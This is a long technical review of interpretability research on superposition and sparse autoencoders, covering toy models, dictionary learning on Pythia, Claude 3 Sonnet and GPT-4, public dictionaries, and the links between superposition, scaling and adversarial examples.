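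Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, avoided the shortage of neurons by using more neurons than features. They generated 512 features, with about eight active at a time, and compressed them into 64 numbers with a random matrix. They then trained networks with 1,024 neurons to recover the features. Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss, but in some networks most neurons were polysemantic, while in others most neurons were each dedicated to a single feature. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the features had exactly one dedicated neuron each, and five had two.

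The dedicated neurons had negative biases, which presumably kept them inactive when the only input was weak interference. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started training with biases of about −1, which reliably produced networks with mostly dedicated neurons. When the task was to compute absolute values, they also had to use a high learning rate or reduce weight decay, which pulls the biases back towards zero.

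Making the neurons more monosemantic did not raise the loss in the recovery task, but the extra neurons required more computation. A simple attempt to reduce that computation by making the network sparse raised the loss substantially. Even the most monosemantic networks kept about 64 highly polysemantic neurons.

### Why most effort went to dictionary learning

By October 2023, Anthropic had explored all three routes and given up on designing models without superposition. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Monosemanticity* that they had even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but individual neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

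Their explanation uses a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. The input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each calls for a different next token. Language models train on cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model is always right about A and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for a loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is polysemantic and fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a lower loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

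This counterexample shows that a network can be free of superposition and still not have a neuron for each of its features. The 2022 plan had treated these two properties together. The merged neuron resembles McGrath's confused feature.

The example depends on a shortage of neurons. With four neurons, the model could dedicate one to each feature and reach a loss of zero. Jermyn and colleagues' networks similarly had more neurons than they needed. Bricken and colleagues nevertheless concluded that changing the architecture would not produce fully monosemantic language models. They noted that squared error, which Jermyn and colleagues had used, does not necessarily favour merged features in the same way.

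Dictionary learning avoids this objection because its training loss can be a squared error, whatever loss the language model was trained on. It also works on existing models. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic algorithms and chose the sparse autoencoder, which researchers at Conjecture had already used to recover known features from artificial data. It could handle billions of examples. Its limited power was also useful, because a more powerful algorithm might find features in the activations that the network itself cannot extract. A sparse autoencoder extracts features using roughly the same operations as an MLP layer.

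### Mixture-of-experts models

Elhage and colleagues suggested that mixture-of-experts models might have less superposition without being weaker. A mixture-of-experts layer divides its neurons into blocks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Neurons for German text then don't have to run on French text, so the model can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation. Superposition is useful because features are active much more rarely than neurons. A mixture of experts takes advantage of the same difference by leaving most neurons unused on each token, so overlapping features should help it less.

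Developers adopted the mixture-of-experts design widely, mainly for efficiency. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, name Qwen3, Mixtral and Gemini as examples. They tested Elhage and colleagues' prediction by splitting the toy model's hidden layer into experts. A dense network put 100 features into 20 dimensions, while the alternatives divided those dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. As predicted, superposition fell as the number of experts rose. However, the sharp borders between phases mostly disappeared, which weakens the hope that superposition must vanish completely at some point.

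Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that mixture-of-experts models could be easier to interpret without performing worse. Their dense network's loss was about 0.03 to 0.08 lower, although the gap narrowed with more experts. But both designs had the same total number of weights, and the mixtures used only a fifth to a quarter of theirs on any input. The 2022 argument was about models that use equal computation, so the result neither confirms nor refutes the claim that superposition would no longer be an advantage.

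*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) adds evidence from trained language models by comparing how well classifiers detect a concept from one neuron and from several. In mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron often did almost as well as a larger group, while in dense models single neurons did much worse. The paper presents this as evidence of reduced superposition in mixture-of-experts models. But the test more directly shows that concepts line up with neurons, which could also happen because the features have rotated towards the neuron axes.

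### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) returned to the first route by restricting connections. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. With so few connections, a model cannot easily spread a concept across many neurons.

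The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens, and searched for the smallest part of the model that could do each one when the activations of everything else were replaced with their average values. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss on the training text. One circuit chooses between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. One neuron detects the opening mark and another records its type. An attention head then uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the type from the second to the end of the string. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections.

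Gao and colleagues put the explanations to a harder test with a circuit for closing nested lists. The circuit estimates nesting depth by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text, so they predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The prediction held for that model and for dense models of similar ability, which they had not used to work out the circuit.

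Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run as dense models of comparable capability. Gao and colleagues consider them "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". Some of the extra computation comes from hardware that processes sparse weights inefficiently and from training methods that leave many neurons unused, so the figure does not measure the value of superposition alone. The models still had some polysemantic nodes, especially in circuits for harder tasks. Gao and colleagues think wider layers might remove these, or that a little superposition may always be advantageous.

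They also tried a version of the hybrid route, training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned "bridges" that translate between their activations. Each bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose hidden units are the sparse model's activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change over to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar edit to the signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

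*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports explanations for a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in such models, far more than in Pythia-70m, a small dense language model. The first route has therefore produced models that are useful for research, as Elhage and colleagues hoped, but no competitive language model without superposition.

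### Why the paper was easy to build on

Because the toy model's features are known, anyone can test an explanation or a decoding method against them. The experiments also take very little compute. For their diagrams of five-neuron networks, Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 networks at each setting and showed the best one. They published one notebook that reproduces the core diagrams and another for the theoretical phase diagrams. The paper ends with a long list of open questions.

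"Toy Models of Superposition" included invited comments from outside researchers. Several announced new work, including experiments by Jermyn and colleagues, a study of superposition by Redwood Research and Conjecture's tests of sparse autoencoders. Wu and Mossing wrote that the paper's results had been surprisingly easy to replicate.

People outside the large laboratories could also take part. In *minor interpretability exploration 2 extending superposition*, an independent researcher used Anthropic's notebook to try 26 other activation functions in place of the ReLU. Sigmoid produced much more superposition, and tanh eliminated it. In *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition*, a reader explains the model as groundwork for an experiment on whether features that are never important at the same time tend to overlap.

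In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) describe sparse autoencoders as the product of a theoretical hypothesis that researchers verified in a toy setting and then scaled up into a practical tool. They call this an "attractive scientific pipeline" and hope to repeat it with ideas from renormalisation, which physicists use to describe a system at coarser and coarser scales.

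The actual history was less orderly. The toy model was built on the assumption that features are linear. Yun and colleagues had applied dictionary learning to a transformer a year before the paper, and Anthropic settled on sparse autoencoders partly because its attempts to design models without superposition had failed. Greenspan and colleagues also hope to prove limits on how much the details left out of a description can affect the model's behaviour, whereas Elhage and colleagues had in mind a guarantee based on listing every feature.

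## The first sparse autoencoders on language models, 2022 to 2024

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs its input vector through a hidden layer that is usually much wider than the vector but mostly inactive. In this research, the vector holds a language model's activations on one token. Each hidden unit is called a latent. Many papers call it a feature instead, which assumes that it corresponds to something the language model represents.

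### How the method works

In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an activation vector x goes through two steps:

f = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The encoder subtracts the same vector c, which starts out as a kind of average of the data, from every activation and multiplies the result by a matrix E. It then adds a bias for each latent and replaces negative numbers with zero, which gives a list f with one entry per latent. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by that latent's column of D, adds up the results and adds c back. Each column has length 1 and gives the latent's direction in activation space.

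Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The second term is the L1 penalty. Apart from the bias c, the full loss is the sparse coding objective described earlier. Older algorithms search for the best coefficients separately for each vector, while the encoder computes them in one pass. The columns of D need a fixed length because the autoencoder could otherwise halve every latent and double the length of its column, which would lower the penalty without making the latents sparser.

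The encoder does the same job as the toy model's output layer. In the earlier interference example, the feature directions are (1, 0) and (0.2, 0.98). If only the second feature is active, with value 1, reading along the two directions gives 0.2 and 1. An encoder that multiplies both readings by 1.25 and has biases of −0.25 produces latents of 0 and 1, which removes the false signal. The correction is exact only at this value; a feature value of 0.5 would come out as about 0.38. The sparse autoencoder performs the toy model's two steps in the opposite order, first recovering the features and then compressing them.

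The penalty also makes latent activations too small. If a single latent has to reproduce the number 2 and λ is 1, the loss at activation f is (f − 2)² + f, which is lowest at f = 1.5. Later designs changed the penalty partly for this reason.

A sparse autoencoder can have a good dictionary but a poor encoder. In 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined the dictionary and encoder separately by keeping a trained decoder and computing new coefficients with a sparse approximation algorithm. Autoencoders with a high L0, the average number of latents active on one input, had better dictionaries, even when the new coefficients had a low L0.

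During training, some latents stop responding to any input. Bricken and colleagues reset these "dead" latents four times. They picked inputs that the autoencoder reconstructed badly and set the dead latents' weights to point toward them. They kept the encoder weights small so that the revived latents would respond only weakly at first.

The design carries over all five idealizations of the toy model:

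| Part of the autoencoder | Assumption |
|---|---|
| The output is a sum of fixed directions | Features are linear |
| Each latent has one value and one direction | Features are one-dimensional |
| The penalty charges for every active latent | Features are sparse |
| The penalty ignores which latents are active together | Features are independent |
| The researcher sets the number of latents before training | The number of features is known |

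The last two are weaker than the others, because an autoencoder can still learn features that tend to occur together, and researchers can train dictionaries of several sizes. The autoencoder also has no equivalent of the toy model's importance weights. Training penalizes an error in x according to its size, regardless of how much it affects the language model's next token. Bricken and colleagues point out one advantage of this. Because training never uses the language model's output, a latent's effect on that output is an independent test of what the latent means.

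To find out what a latent responds to, researchers run the language model on a large body of text, record the latent's value on every token and collect the passages with the highest values. A person or another language model then writes a description that fits those passages. But the top passages can mislead. For the toy-model neurons that had one main feature and several weak ones, they would mostly show the main feature. A careful evaluation also includes passages on which the latent is weakly active.

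### A test with known features

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tried the method at Conjecture, an AI company in London, and published *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* in December 2022, three months after *Toy models of superposition*. They generated artificial activations from twice as many features as dimensions. Only a few features were active at a time, some were more common than others, and some tended to occur together.

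To score a dictionary, they found the learned direction most similar to each true feature and averaged the cosine similarities. With a suitable λ, the autoencoder recovered the true directions almost completely. This surprised them, because an autoencoder can reconstruct its input well without finding the right directions, and it did so when λ was too small. Recovery worked for values of λ across an almost tenfold range and for dictionaries up to eight times as large as the number of features.

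Like Olshausen and Field's check with artificial images, this shows that the algorithm works on data that are sparse sums of fixed directions, but it doesn't show that a language model's activations have that structure.

Because nobody has a list of a language model's features, the three researchers looked for ways to judge an autoencoder without one. On the artificial data, latents began to die when the dictionary was too large, the loss levelled off near the right λ, and dictionaries of different sizes agreed best when the smaller one was the right size. They then trained autoencoders on a six-layer language model. No latents died even in the largest dictionaries, and dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different directions. The dictionaries may have been too small or the training too short, or language models may have no consistent features of this kind.

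Conjecture's report gave "very weak, tentative evidence" that a model with 256 dimensions had more than 100,000 features. Sharkey later regretted publishing the number because many readers had made too much of it. He also strongly suspected that the language-model autoencoders had not trained for long enough.

Researchers disagreed about how useful artificial data was for improving the method. Bricken and colleagues said toy models with known features were crucial to their early progress, and the bias c came from such tests. Google DeepMind's team trained autoencoders on the 2022 toy model and found it "too toy" to be an interesting proxy for language models.

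### Pythia, September 2023

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues continued this work under Sharkey's supervision in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). They mainly studied the residual streams of two small public language models, Pythia-70M (512 dimensions) and Pythia-410M (1,024 dimensions). Each autoencoder's encoder and decoder shared one matrix, as in the toy model. The main comparison used dictionaries with twice as many latents as dimensions. A training run took less than an hour on one GPU.

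They measured interpretability with an automated method that OpenAI had developed for neurons. GPT-4 reads five passages that strongly activate a latent and writes a description of it. GPT-3.5 uses only this description to predict the latent's value on every token of ten further passages, five with high activations and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual values.

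By this measure, latents scored far higher in the early layers than the coordinates of the residual stream, random directions, or the directions found by principal component analysis and independent component analysis (which looks for statistically independent signals). Their advantage shrank in later layers, and by layer 4 of the smaller model they scored about the same as independent component analysis. In the last layer they were barely better than the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that autoencoders may work less well in later layers, or that latents there may be easier to explain by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 did not see.

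Many scores were modest even in an early layer. The first five latents in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The latent that scored −0.11 was described as "actions performed by a subject or object", and GPT-3.5's predictions from that description correlated slightly negatively with the latent's actual activations.

Dictionaries with fewer latents than there were activation dimensions scored about as well as larger ones, although they reconstructed the activations less accurately. A high score therefore does not show that a model uses superposition to store more features than it has dimensions.

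A second test checked whether the model uses the information in the latents. In a sentence such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", the model should continue with "Bob". Cunningham and colleagues recorded the latents while running Pythia-410M on a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob". They then ran the model on the original sentence and changed a few latents to the recorded values. This shifted the prediction towards "Vanessa" with fewer and smaller changes than editing principal components did. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage.

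The dictionaries also lost information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so this is a serious loss from changing a single layer. In MLP layers, so many latents died that the remaining ones sometimes did not outnumber the neurons. The researchers presented the work only as a step towards a complete list of features.

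### A one-layer transformer, October 2023

Bricken and colleagues studied a much smaller model more thoroughly. It had one attention layer and one MLP layer with 512 neurons. In such a model, each latent has an almost linear effect on the scores for the next token, so researchers can calculate which tokens it makes more likely. The team trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on eight billion activation vectors and concentrated on one with 4,096.

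One of the dictionary's latents responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens, but 81 per cent of the tokens on which this latent is active. The share is 98 per cent when the latent is strongly active and 25 per cent when it is barely active. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron responded specifically to Arabic script, and the most similar one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers trained a second transformer from a different random start and fitted a new dictionary, they found a latent whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the original Arabic latent.

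They had picked this example because Arabic script is easy to identify automatically. To judge more typical latents, one of the researchers scored 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at examples of activations from weak to strong, and gave up to 14 points for a confident, specific and consistent explanation. The median was 12 for latents and zero for neurons, so he could not form a hypothesis for a typical neuron. Beyond the chosen examples, latents also tended to match between the two transformers. The median correlation between a latent and its closest match in the other transformer was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

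To measure how much of the layer the latents explained, Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP activations with the autoencoder's output. This raised the loss 21 per cent as much as deleting the activations did, so the 4,096 latents recovered 79 per cent of the layer's contribution. The largest dictionary, with 32 times as many latents, recovered 94.5 per cent. The researchers warned against reading such figures as progress towards a complete explanation, because each further gain may require more latents than the last.

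Clear latents might also reflect patterns in text that have little to do with what the language model learned. As a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix and trained another autoencoder on the scrambled model. Many of the new latents responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later reported that several measures of autoencoder quality are broadly similar for random and trained transformers. High scores on those measures therefore don't by themselves show that latents describe learned computation. The tests in which Bricken and colleagues changed a latent and observed the output are better evidence.

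Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, reproduced the main results on another one-layer model. Many of his latents were interpretable, but more than half belonged to a group that was very rarely active. Almost all of these had the same encoder direction, which he could not interpret. A latent's encoder and decoder directions were often quite different, with a median cosine similarity of 0.5. Bricken and colleagues had found that such differences can help distinguish latents with similar meanings. These latents have similar decoder directions, but their encoder directions can be further apart.

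The study showed that, in one very small language model, a typical latent is much easier to understand than a typical neuron, and that some latents affect the output as their descriptions suggest. It did not show that the method would work on a large model. Bricken and colleagues estimated that, for a single layer of 10,000 neurons, an autoencoder with 100 latents per neuron would have about 20 billion parameters and might cost more to train than the language model itself.

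### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, 2024

Seven months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model Anthropic had released that March. They trained the autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected abstract features and where the vectors have fewer dimensions than in an MLP layer. Before the largest run, they trained many smaller autoencoders to learn how best to divide a given amount of computation between more latents and longer training. The loss fell steadily and predictably as computation increased.

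"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports results for three dictionaries and counts a latent as dead if it was not active on any of ten million sample tokens. The number of live latents in the last column is calculated from the paper's reported shares of dead latents.

| Latents in the dictionary | Share dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
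| 33.6 million | about 65% | about 12 million |

On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

Many latents responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the autoencoders had been trained only on activations from text. The best known latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all the text and images that activated it most strongly referred to the bridge. Other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions also activated it, but more weakly.

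For a short time in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which this latent was fixed at a high value. "Golden Gate Claude" brought the bridge into conversations about almost anything, and sometimes claimed to be the bridge. This showed that a direction found without labels in a commercial model could change the model's behaviour in the way the direction's description suggested. The latent's normal values are far lower, so the demonstration did not show what it does at those values.

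*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to the name of the Golden Gate Bridge latent because most of the tokens that activate it have nothing to do with the bridge. The name fits only when the activation is high. This is consistent with Anthropic's findings, because weak activations are much more common than strong ones. But someone monitoring a model could be misled if they treated every activation of a "deception" latent as a sign of deception.

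Templeton and colleagues found latents related to deception, power-seeking and biological weapons. They cautioned against inferring much from the existence of these latents, since a model can represent the concept of lying without lying. They also said that the latents they discussed in detail were not a representative sample.

In June 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, which describes a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. Their autoencoder kept a fixed number of latents active instead of using an L1 penalty. When they passed GPT-4's activations through it, GPT-4 performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. OpenAI acknowledged that many of the latents were hard to interpret and suggested that fully mapping a frontier model's concepts might take billions or trillions of latents.

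The two projects answered the practical question that Bricken and colleagues had left open. They showed that sparse autoencoders could run on the largest commercial models of the time and still produce many latents that people could understand. Neither project came close to completely describing even one layer.

### Public dictionaries

Outsiders could not study the Sonnet and GPT-4 dictionaries directly because they had no access to the models' activations. Google DeepMind made such work possible in the summer of 2024 by releasing Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for the openly available Gemma 2 models. The set covers every layer of the two smaller models and has more than 30 million latents in total. Anyone can download the models and the dictionaries, change a latent and observe the result. In April 2025, the interpretability company Goodfire released autoencoders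 for DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters.

Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025 and covers the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It combines sparse autoencoders with transcoders, which reproduce a layer's computation instead of its activations. Google DeepMind described it as the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI company. Its dictionaries have more than a trillion parameters in total, far more than the Gemma 3 models themselves.

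### Why a count of latents is not a count of features

The researchers chose 34 million as the number of latents in the dictionary, so it is not a count of the things Claude 3 Sonnet represents. In the toy model, the experimenters also chose the number of features, but the data actually contained that many.

Counting only live latents does not solve the problem. The figure of 12 million depends on the sample of ten million tokens that Templeton and colleagues used to check for activity. A latent that is active once in 20 million tokens would probably have been counted as dead, even if it represented a real but rare concept. A live latent may also represent nothing. Of the 4,096 latents in Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary, 168 were dead and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million. They thought the 292 were a by-product of training the autoencoder.

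The number of latents can also differ from the number of features because they do not match one to one. A dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The dictionary of 4,096 had three, and larger ones had more. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that mainly responded to the word "the" in different contexts. One cannot tell from the count whether these are separate features of the model or pieces of a few broader ones.

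A large dictionary can also miss features. Templeton and colleagues found that Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but their largest dictionary had latents for only about 60 per cent of them. They thought the dictionary was probably orders of magnitude short of a complete set of Sonnet's features.

The density of latents also cannot be used to estimate the density of features in the toy model's sense, because it depends partly on the λ and dictionary size the researchers chose. Fewer than 300 of 12 million live latents are active at a time, so an average latent is active on less than one token in about 39,000. Features this rare would strongly favour superposition in the toy model. Anthropic did not publish the width of Sonnet's residual stream, so outsiders cannot work out the number of latents per dimension.

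There may be no correct number of features. When Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty, accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly, with no bend in the curve to mark one setting as right. They took this as some evidence against a single correct decomposition. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of features, and that smaller dictionaries summarise this set more coarsely. They also allowed that some features might form continuous families, in which case the question of how many features there are "may not be well-posed".

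## Whether trained networks use superposition

Researchers choose the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, so its size cannot show that a language model represents more features than it has dimensions. Much of the other evidence is that individual neurons are polysemantic, which is easy to mistake for superposition. Superposition is a property of a whole layer, and showing it requires counting the layer's features.

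### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

The two features in the earlier example, with directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), make both neurons polysemantic but do not interfere with each other. Rotating the directions onto the neuron axes would give each feature its own neuron. No rotation can do this for three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, because rotation leaves their dot products at −½.

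Shi and colleagues therefore adopt a definition by Prieto and colleagues that does not mention neurons. Under this definition, features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can recover all their values to a stated accuracy. The decoder condition is needed because overlap can destroy information. If the three features at 120 degrees are all active with the same value, their directions add up to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features. Even this definition does not require more features than dimensions, because two features can share a dimension while the layer has others unused. The stronger claim that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions requires counting the recoverable features and showing that they outnumber the dimensions.

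Researchers can count the toy model's features by inspecting its weights, but in a trained network they can be wrong even about whether a neuron is polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that the inputs that activate a neuron may have a word form in common. A neuron that fires for both river banks and savings banks may be detecting the word "bank". Researchers can also wrongly conclude that a neuron has a single meaning. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that the top examples for random directions show a coherent pattern about as often as those for real neurons.

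### Compound words in Pythia

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for superposition in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained classifiers to detect a given feature from only a few neurons. One set of features was 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", which mean something different from their parts and reach the model as separate tokens.

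For each compound, the researchers searched for neurons that fired on the full phrase but not when either word had a different partner. They found many that did this almost perfectly. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a sample of ten billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe", so a researcher who looked only at the strongest activations would have missed the other phrases.

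No single neuron identified "social security" reliably, but three neurons from one layer did so together. Each also fired for other phrases, but these differed from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the researchers observed. Two-word phrases are well suited to superposition because only one can end at a given token, so their features are never active together. In the toy model, most of the error comes from overlapping features that are active at the same time.

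The models also had neurons that seemed to represent a single feature, as Elhage and colleagues had expected. One fired on French text. Setting it to zero raised the loss on French by 8 per cent in the smallest model, while a similar intervention in the largest raised it by only 0.2 per cent. Gurnee and colleagues caution that it is hard to rule out that such a neuron also represents a rare second feature.

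To test whether the features had merely rotated away from the neurons, Gurnee and colleagues compared individual neurons with random combinations of neurons. The individual neurons predicted the compound words better, which suggests that the neuron axes matter in the model and that a plain rotation is not the explanation.

A harder problem is that a classifier may need several neurons because the feature combines simpler ones. The models had separate neurons for a person's sex and for whether the person was alive, so a classifier for "living female soccer player" would need three neurons even if each had only one meaning.

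Gurnee and colleagues did not count features either. They argued that a model must have more features than neurons because text contains so many phrases, names and facts. GPT-3, for example, has about five million neurons and probably stores information about more people than that. This argument is plausible, but it assumes that each person has a separate feature. A model might instead represent many people by combining features such as nationality and profession. The compound-word experiment is good evidence that early layers detect phrases with shared neurons, but the claim that the layer holds more features than neurons still rests on an argument about how much information language models store.

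### Polysemanticity by accident

Features can also come to share a neuron when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues showed this in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), using a model similar to the 2022 toy model but with at least as many neurons as features. A penalty on the activations pushed each feature towards a single neuron.

Before training, the weights are random, so each feature is connected slightly more strongly to one neuron than to the others. Training amplifies this difference until that neuron alone represents the feature. With m neurons, two features have the same strongest neuron with probability 1/m. In half of these cases, their weights have opposite signs and the two features form an antipodal pair. The output ReLU then removes the interference that would otherwise cause training to separate them.

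Since n features form about n²/2 pairs, a layer of m neurons should have about n²/4m shared (polysemantic) neurons. For 256 features, the formula gives 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 and four in a layer of 4,096, even though the larger layer has 16 neurons for each feature. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks across this range and found that the number of shared neurons followed the formula closely.

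The training inputs contained only one active feature at a time. If two features on the same neuron sometimes appeared together, they would partly cancel, and training would tend to move them to separate neurons to reduce the resulting error. The effect may therefore be weaker in networks trained on real data, where features occur together.

If accidental sharing were the only cause of polysemantic neurons, a layer would have no more features than neurons, and interpretability researchers would not need a dictionary larger than the layer. Jermyn and colleagues also found that equally good toy networks could differ greatly in how many of their neurons were polysemantic. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much rotation, accidental sharing and a shortage of dimensions each contribute to polysemanticity in a trained model.

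### Loss and model width

If a model stores features in superposition, its loss should depend on its width in a specific way. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) derived this relationship in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, using a version of the toy model in which some features are more common than others. They controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks weights. Negative weight decay pushed every feature vector towards length 1, so the network represented all features regardless of frequency.

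A network with little superposition represents only the most common features, so its loss depends on how often the others occur. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α greater than 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1), where m is the network's width. For α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only about 13 per cent.

With strong superposition, the loss comes from interference instead. The squared entries of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so in m dimensions they average 1/m. The squared overlap of two random directions therefore also averages 1/m, and doubling the width halves it. Liu and colleagues found that the loss of their toy model fell roughly as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequency distributions, though not for very steep ones.

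They then compared this prediction with four families of open language models. Shi and colleagues report a fitted exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. To decide whether these models were in the strong-superposition regime, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and examined the language-model head, the final matrix, which has one vector per token.

Superposition is easy to find in a language model's output head, where more than 50,000 tokens share at most a few thousand dimensions, so their vectors must overlap. Liu and colleagues add evidence about how they overlap, but their analysis does not cover the intermediate layers, where researchers usually train sparse autoencoders. Other theories also predict that loss falls as a power of model size, so a stronger test would change the interference in a language model and check whether its loss changes by the predicted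 amount.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a network makes a mistake. Elhage and colleagues suspected that superposition makes such examples easier to create. If a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others, activating all 50 by 0.05 adds 0.25 to its readout. This total can exceed a bias that would have suppressed any one of the 50 signals alone.

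Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions, using toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Making the features sparser increased both superposition and vulnerability, as Elhage and colleagues had found. Training the models on adversarial examples made them more robust and reduced the number of features per dimension. However, vulnerability also depended on how the features were arranged. It fell for a while when they formed antipodal pairs, probably because each feature then overlaps with only one other, which leaves an attacker little to exploit.

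Nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis could test only whether training for robustness changes it. They used versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that had been trained to resist attacks of different strengths. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately at the same sparsity. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation. One alternative is that training against attacks might remove small irregular variations that a sparse dictionary reconstructs badly, without changing the number of features. Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Bereska and colleagues in which robust training sometimes increased the number of features, as estimated from the activity of autoencoder latents.

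*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson et al., 2025) avoids autoencoders by treating a classifier's classes as its features, since their directions can be read from the last layer's weights. According to Shi and colleagues' summary of the results, attacks on small synthetic models pointed almost exactly in the directions predicted from the overlaps between classes. When the models had as many dimensions as classes, the learned directions were perpendicular and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. In vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, attacks followed the overlaps more closely as the researchers narrowed the layer before the output.

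These experiments are good evidence that superposition can cause adversarial vulnerability, but much weaker evidence that it does so in ordinary networks. A successful attack on an ordinary network does not show that the network uses superposition.

### Polytopes

Elhage and colleagues doubted that the pentagons and other regular shapes would carry over to real networks. In their survey, Shi and colleagues report these shapes only from toy models, where they depend on the model's design. A toy model with a different loss put its features into one large overlapping block. Correlated features formed clusters and rings, which look more like the structures researchers have reported in language models. Some of those structures are curved or span several dimensions.

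Researchers also cannot tell from the scaling result whether a language model contains polytopes. The result depends on the average squared overlap between feature directions. For a given number of features, this average can be the same whether the space is divided into small perpendicular polygons or every direction overlaps slightly with every other. To find a polytope, researchers would first have to identify the directions of all the features in it. Features in language also differ widely in how often they occur, and such differences distorted the pentagon in the toy model.

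### Why computing takes more room than storing

The residual stream stores features that earlier layers have already computed. Detecting "social security" is harder than storing a feature, because the neurons must compute a new feature from two tokens. The absolute-value experiment showed that a small network can compute with shared neurons, and later theoretical work examines how much computation this allows.

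Adler and Shavit (2024), whose work Shi and colleagues review, studied networks whose inputs are many yes-or-no features, only a few of which are "yes" at once. The network must output a list of ANDs, each of which is "yes" only when two particular inputs are both "yes". If only a few answers are "yes" at a time, the number of dimensions needed to store them grows with the logarithm of the number of answers. For a million answers, that is about 20 multiplied by a constant.

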